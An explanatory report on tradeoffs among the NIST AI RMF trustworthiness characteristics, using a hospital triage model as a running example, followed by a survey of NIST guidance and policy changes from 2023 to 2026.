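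However, a loss of accuracy does not always make a model less fair. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) measured how often VaultGemma and Gemma 3 rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a similar sentence without the stereotype. On one standard test, where a neutral model would score 50, VaultGemma scored 58.0 and Gemma 3 scored 63.0, so the private model was less biased. The results were mixed when the models wrote their own text. On question answering and predictions from tables, the models mostly performed near chance, so those tests revealed little about bias. VaultGemma was the only public language model of its kind available to the researchers, so it is hard to generalize from either study.

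### Accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some kinds of data, however many examples a developer has. The paper studies robustness against an adversary who slightly alters a model's inputs. NIST defines robustness more broadly.

The proof uses an artificial task with two classes. One strong feature indicates the correct class 95 percent of the time. Many weak features each carry very little information, but their average is almost always right, so a classifier that relies on it can exceed 99 percent accuracy. An adversary can shift every weak feature slightly so that the average indicates the wrong class, while the strong feature stays the same.

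In normal data, the strong feature and the average disagree about 5 percent of the time, and the average is right. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy is wrong in only one case in 100, so it must follow the average in at least four-fifths of these disagreements. Under attack, the average is wrong, so the two also disagree in the 95 percent of cases where the strong feature is right. These disagreements are indistinguishable from the normal ones, so the classifier again follows the average at least four-fifths of the time. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, both indicate the wrong class. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most one-fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent.

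More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability q and the classifier's error rate on normal data is at most e, its accuracy under attack is at most e × q/(1 − q). A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent both with and without an attack, so in this example giving up four points of normal accuracy gains a great deal of robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues found that training on altered versions of real images reduced accuracy on unaltered ones when they used the full datasets, but could improve it when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits. The robust models also relied on features that made more sense to people, so robustness may sometimes help interpretability.

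*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. A triage model might learn that patients who arrive by ambulance are urgent, then fail when the city changes its ambulance policy. The paper argues that models should rely on causes, which remain predictive when conditions change. A model that relies on causes could score worse on last year's records and still be more accurate next year. But the developer has to know which features are causes, and this is often difficult in medicine.

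Training a language model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other tasks, a related tradeoff that researchers call the "safety tax." *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to robust training of image classifiers and defines the loss as inevitable. More recent results suggest that the loss depends heavily on the training method. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two existing methods lowered a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on general tasks by an average of 4.87 and 7.33 points, while the researchers' own method raised them by 0.44 points and made the model safer.

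*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) partly explains the tradeoff between safety and reasoning. Standard safety training disturbs a model's general reasoning by making it imitate whole responses that it did not write, although only a small part of each response determines whether it is safe. Unlike the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved, this tradeoff seems to come largely from the training method. An organization that finds a tradeoff should therefore check whether another method would reduce it before deciding which characteristic to sacrifice.

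### A conflict within fairness

Two reasonable standards of fairness can also conflict with each other. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017, in work on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with the following identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the hospital's model, the symbols mean:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group's patients who need urgent care.
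- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who need urgent care.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of urgent patients whom the model misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-urgent patients whom the model flags.

The identity follows from these definitions. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all patients, and it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the share of all patients who are falsely flagged, and dividing that by the share who are non-urgent, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

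Suppose 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B need urgent care. For both groups, the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2. With 100 patients in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 50 | 20 |
| Urgent patients with a flag | 40 | 16 |
| Urgent patients without a flag | 10 | 4 |
| Non-urgent patients | 50 | 80 |
| Non-urgent patients with a flag | 10 | 4 |
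| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of urgent patients in each. But a non-urgent patient in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the model raises some false alarms, the hospital cannot equalize all three measures. Demelius and colleagues list all three as common standards of group fairness.

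The hospital could equalize the false positive rates by giving up one of the other standards. If it raised group B's rate to 20 percent and the model still caught 16 urgent patients, the model would also flag 16 non-urgent ones, and only half of group B's flags would be correct. If it lowered group A's rate to 5 percent and kept the PPV at 0.8, the model would catch only 10 of group A's 50 urgent patients.

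The unequal false alarms may be the most acceptable of these outcomes in an emergency department, where missing a patient is worse than raising a false alarm. They may be less acceptable in a criminal court, where a false alarm could keep someone in jail. The hospital should also check whether the base rates are right. If doctors tend to overlook urgent illness in group B, its true rate may be higher than 20 percent, and the calculation would undercount the missed patients.

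### The weakest characteristic and the balance

NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also says that organizations must balance the characteristics, and that all of them rarely apply in every setting. These statements can lead to different decisions. Suppose the hospital scores two models from 0 to 10 on each characteristic:

| Characteristic | Model X | Model Y |
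|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 9 | 6 |
| Safe | 9 | 6 |
| Secure and resilient | 9 | 6 |
| Accountable and transparent | 9 | 6 |
| Explainable and interpretable | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy-enhanced | 9 | 6 |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | 8 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 8 | 6 |

Model Y ranks first under a weakest-link rule, but Model X ranks first on average because its other strengths make up for its poor explanations. Few tradeoffs would be worthwhile under a strict weakest-link rule, since they would help only if they raised the lowest score.

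The choice also depends on which characteristics apply, so whoever decides that can determine the result. If the hospital decided that explainability did not matter for this use, Model X's lowest score would be 8 and the hospital would choose it under either rule.

On the most charitable reading, NIST wants organizations to set a minimum for each relevant characteristic and make tradeoffs only above those minimums. "Only as strong as its weakest characteristics" would then mean that excellent security cannot make up for serious unfairness. This reading fits the instruction in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* to stop development and deployment when the risk is unacceptable, whatever the system's other merits.

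The Core only partly supports this reading. Under Measure, NIST asks organizations to demonstrate that a system is valid, reliable and safe, and that its remaining risk is within their tolerance. For security, privacy and fairness, it asks them only to evaluate or examine each and document it. An organization could document a serious privacy problem and still achieve the privacy outcome as NIST words it.

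The result would also depend on the hospital's minimums. A minimum of 5 for explainability would exclude Model X, while a minimum of 3 would admit it, and the hospital would then choose it for its higher average. The hospital should therefore set the minimums before it scores the models. Otherwise, it could choose minimums that favor the model it already prefers.

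## How NIST guidance has used the characteristics since 2023

In the Core of the AI RMF, NIST asks organizations to integrate the seven characteristics into their policies, processes, procedures and practices (Govern 1.2). The hospital with the triage model could do this with a purchasing policy that requires vendors to report error rates by age group. Organizations then evaluate each system under Measure 2.5 to 2.11, which has one outcome for each characteristic, in the order NIST lists them.

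The match is close but not exact. Measure 2.9, on explainability and interpretability, also includes validating the model, which overlaps with Measure 2.5. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, which is not one of the seven. Under Measure 1.1, an organization may leave a characteristic unmeasured if it documents the omission. The hospital could still follow the framework if it documented that it cannot measure how well nurses understand the model's explanations.

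### Suggested actions in the Playbook

The Playbook is NIST's companion to the Core, with suggested actions for each outcome. Organizations can adopt as many or as few suggestions as they like, and NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. The table below counts the suggested actions for each characteristic in *Measure*, the Playbook page for the Measure function.

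| Outcome | Characteristic | Suggested actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.5 | Valid and reliable | 15 | Document the assumptions behind any proxy, so that it reflects the concept it stands for |
| Measure 2.6 | Safe | 7 | Test the system beyond its known limits and record the conditions in which it fails safely |
| Measure 2.7 | Secure and resilient | 10 | Run simulated attacks and record how the system responds |
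| Measure 2.8 | Accountable and transparent | 6 | Keep statistics on how often operators override the system |
| Measure 2.9 | Explainable and interpretable | 11 | Where possible, use inherently explainable models, such as decision trees |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy-enhanced | 8 | Monitor internal queries for patterns that isolate one person's records |
| Measure 2.11 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | 24 | Define how much performance may differ between groups |

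Fairness has 24 of the 81 actions, but that does not mean NIST considers it the most important characteristic. Several of the 24 overlap, and the safety list is short partly because NIST refers readers to the Manage function for more. The fairness list is probably also long because the framework does not define fairness in a measurable way.

### Measure 2.11 step by step

The Playbook is much more detailed than the Core on how to evaluate fairness and bias. In it, NIST breaks the assessment of computational and statistical bias into five steps:

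1. Identify the types of harm, such as an unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some people, or stereotyping. A triage model mainly affects allocation and service.
2. Identify the groups that the system might harm, including overlapping ones, such as elderly patients who speak little English.
3. Quantify the harms with a general fairness metric, if one is appropriate, and with metrics developed together with the affected communities.
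4. Look for differences between groups that are significant in that setting.
5. Refine the analysis for smaller and overlapping groups, and consider bias against single individuals.

The third step requires a choice that NIST leaves to the organization. NIST gives demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds as examples of general metrics. Demographic parity would require the hospital's model to flag the same share of patients in every group. Equal opportunity would require it to flag the same share of urgent patients in every group. Equalized odds would also require equal false positive rates.

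The model in the earlier example of groups A and B would satisfy equal opportunity, because it missed the same share of urgent patients in each group. It would fail the other two tests, because it flagged 50 patients in group A but 20 in group B, and its false positive rates were unequal. NIST lists Alexandra Chouldechova's work on such conflicts in its references, but the suggested actions do not mention that the metrics can conflict.

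The fifth step is difficult because small groups provide little data. Suppose the hospital had 12 urgent patients who were elderly and spoke little English, and the model missed 3 of them. The miss rate would be 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 57 percent, so the hospital could not tell whether the model performed worse for this group than for others.

NIST also suggests actions that go beyond statistics, such as looking for data, like credit scores, that can stand in for membership of a demographic group, and checking whether a system screens out people with disabilities. It also suggests working with human factors experts to find out whether the way a system presents its output biases its users. These experts would help the hospital learn whether nurses discount a patient's distress when the model raises no flag.

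A thorough assessment would require data on patients' age, language, ethnicity and disabilities, as well as time from staff and community groups. A small hospital might manage only two or three of the 24 actions. Because the Playbook is voluntary, the hospital could still claim to have used it, so a patient or regulator would learn very little from that claim alone.

### The resource center and its crosswalks

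NIST launched the AIRC on 30 March 2023 to help organizations implement the AI RMF and to promote international alignment with it. The website has the framework's text, the Playbook, a glossary, and examples of how organizations use the framework. It also has crosswalks, tables that match the AI RMF's terms to those of another standard, law or set of principles. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page includes work by outside bodies, such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, and lists the Berkeley taxonomy of trustworthiness alongside the crosswalks.

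In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The crosswalk shows users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

In the crosswalk, NIST matches Measure 2 to checks under 11 AI Verify principles. Seven of the principles have names that also appear in NIST's headings or main definitions: transparency, explainability, safety, security, robustness, fairness and accountability. An eighth, reproducibility, is close to reliability.

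The other three principles have no heading in NIST's list. They are data governance; human agency and oversight; and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. NIST covers parts of them elsewhere, with human oversight under Measure 2.8 in the Playbook and environmental impact under Measure 2.12 in the Core. Privacy is on NIST's list, but none of the 11 principles is called privacy, and data governance is probably the nearest match.

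The crosswalk matches AI Verify's checks to Measure 2 as a whole, so a hospital with AI Verify results would still have to work out which ones help with Measure 2.5 (validity) and which with Measure 2.9 (explainability).

Matching terms can also have different meanings. NIST's *Crosswalk* to four policy documents, which is a draft for comment, matches "valid and reliable" to robustness in the OECD's recommendation on AI, and to robustness, validation and accuracy in the proposed EU AI Act. It also matches "valid and reliable" to "purposeful and performance driven" in Executive Order 13960. That principle is partly about whether a government agency should use AI, because it concerns whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Validity is about whether a system meets the requirements of its intended use, so a system could be valid and still not be worth using.

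### Twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

NIST applied the characteristics to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and audio, in a Profile released on 26 July 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, covers 12 risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. After describing each risk, NIST names the relevant characteristics:

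| Risk | Valid, reliable | Safe | Secure, resilient | Accountable, transparent | Explainable, interpretable | Privacy | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | | ● | | | ● | | |
| Confabulation (false content stated confidently) | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | | ● | ● | | | | |
| Data privacy | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | |
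| Environmental impacts | | ● | | ● | | | |
| Harmful bias or homogenization (overly uniform output) | ● | | | | | | ● |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance) | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Information integrity (such as disinformation) | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | |
| Information security | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | |
| Intellectual property | | | | ● | | ● | ● |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | | ● | | | | ● | ● |
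| Value chain (components from third parties) | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Total** | **6** | **10** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **6** | **6** |

The 12 risks have 43 tags between them, and every risk has at least two, so the characteristics do not divide the risks into separate categories. A team responsible only for privacy would share responsibility for six of them, including intellectual property and abusive images.

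NIST lists "Safe" under ten of the 12 risks, so the label does little to distinguish one from another. NIST also seems to use the word more broadly than in the AI RMF, where a safe system is one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Data privacy is one of the ten risks, for example, but a leak of someone's political opinions would not necessarily endanger any of these.

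NIST does not explain individual tags, and some choices are hard to justify. It does not tag harmful bias as a safety risk, although it warns that a system that performs worse for some groups could leave them worse off than having no system. In a hospital, such a system could endanger their health. NIST tags dangerous content as a security risk after describing "jailbreaking", in which users write prompts that get around a model's restrictions. It says jailbreaking is also relevant to weapons information, but does not tag that as a security risk.

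The tags are also hard to use. NIST says it maps the risks to characteristics in the section on suggested actions and in an appendix, but the tags are in the section that describes the risks. The tables of suggested actions link each action only to risks. To find actions that support privacy, a team would have to look up the six risks with that tag and then sort through all the actions for each one.

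This is true even of Govern 1.2, the outcome specifically about the characteristics. NIST adds two actions to it for generative AI. One is to set a policy for documenting where training data and generated content come from, while balancing this against the proprietary nature of training methods. The other is to set a policy for evaluating a model's risky capabilities and the robustness of its safety measures before and after deployment. These actions correspond roughly to transparency, safety and robustness, but NIST links them to risks such as data privacy and information security.

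### Guidance from December 2025 to November 2026

NIST has published four other relevant documents since December 2025, and the list of seven characteristics is central to only one of them. On 7 April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a Profile for critical infrastructure that would address the characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF".

The note's examples cover the characteristics less evenly than that commitment suggests. They include monitoring systems that resist adversarial inputs, robots with fail-safe controllers, and diagnostic tools that give traceable reasons, but the note does not mention privacy, fairness or bias. A system that chose which neighborhoods would lose electricity in a shortage would raise a question of fairness, even though these concerns may seem less important in a power plant. The examples are not exhaustive, so the finished Profile could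 still cover fairness.

The other three documents have different structures:

- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, organize a preliminary draft around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They cover securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. They exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity, so a hospital using the draft would consider whether attackers could tamper with its model but not whether the model misses more elderly patients.
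- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released on 7 August, sets out a four-stage method for designing customized tests. NIST notes that the AI RMF calls for TEVV, but its announcement and abstract do not mention the seven. Organizations choose what to measure according to their own objectives, so they could include fairness or leave it out.
- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft of 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The abstract does not mention the seven, but the subject is mainly security, and the keywords include privacy breaches. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions on a user's behalf, and is accepting comments until 18 December.

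This is weak evidence that NIST is moving away from the characteristics, because two of the documents concern security and one describes a general method. A change in how NIST describes its work suggests this more strongly. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST said it advanced "reliable, safe, transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced, and fair artificial intelligence". In September 2026, its page on the same field of work mentioned trustworthiness, innovation and US preeminence, but not fairness, privacy or explainability.

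### The revision of the framework

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. NIST repeats the instruction on the AIRC but does not give reasons or say which passages it will change. The likeliest candidates are:

- the definition of fairness, which "includes concerns for equality and equity";
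- Govern 3, under which organizations prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes";
- Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2, which call for diverse teams, including demographic diversity;
- Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability;
- the executive summary, where NIST says responsible AI should produce "equitable and accountable" technology.

The Core does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so NIST will have to decide how broadly to read the instruction. A narrow revision might delete "and equity" from the definition of fairness. That would probably have little effect on testing, because NIST never defined equity or gave a test for it. A broad revision might also remove the advice to compare results across demographic groups, which would make it harder for the hospital to discover that its model misreads elderly patients' vital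 signs.

The instruction names only the AI RMF, but NIST has said it will update the Playbook after it updates the framework. The Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation directly, under the information integrity risk. If NIST removed that risk and the environmental impacts risk from the Profile, six of the 43 tags would disappear, and "accountable and transparent" would be tagged on four risks instead of six.

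The administration put the instruction in a part of the plan about free speech and American values. It argued that developers should build AI with free expression in mind, and that AI the government buys should reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". In an executive order issued the same day on AI models for federal agencies, President Trump argued that DEI can make models less accurate, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

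In the AI RMF's terms, the argument is that pursuing fairness can reduce validity. The image generator is a reasonable example, since a historically false picture is an error if the user asked for an accurate one. But it does not show that the passages in the AI RMF cause such errors. Comparing error rates between groups also measures accuracy, and it can reveal failures that an overall average hides.

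Critics of the plan, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the government should not decide which view of reality AI models must follow. This objection applies more directly to federal purchasing rules than to the AI RMF, which is voluntary. A more practical concern about the AI RMF is that organizations relying on it might stop checking for a risk after references to it are deleted, even though the risk remains.

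NIST can rewrite its definition of fairness, but dropping the subject would be hard to justify. In 2020, Congress told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias, and the Action Plan did not change that statute.

In a March briefing, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks under the Action Plan, but by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, it had not published a revised text. NIST also listed the task of considering a formal guideline based on its program for evaluating deepfake detection, so it may continue to work on deceptive media even if it removes the word "misinformation".

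### The change to "super intelligence"

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed a change in terminology from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (SI). The next day, NIST wrote on its AI program's page that it was updating its communications "as directed" and called the program the SI Program. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, lists super intelligence as a risk discipline alongside cybersecurity and privacy. Hamin's November draft refers to "SI systems".

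NIST uses "SI" more broadly than researchers normally use "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. NIST says it has more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research", which would include work on systems that are very simple by today's standards. The hospital's triage model would be an SI system in NIST's new terminology.

The change does not alter the definitions of the seven characteristics, but it makes NIST's guidance harder to search and compare. The program's page uses both terms, sometimes in the same item. For example, under the heading "Using AI to Enhance Productivity", NIST describes "using SI to improve information access". The page still lists the "NIST AI RMF Team" as a contact, and the framework keeps its 2023 name.
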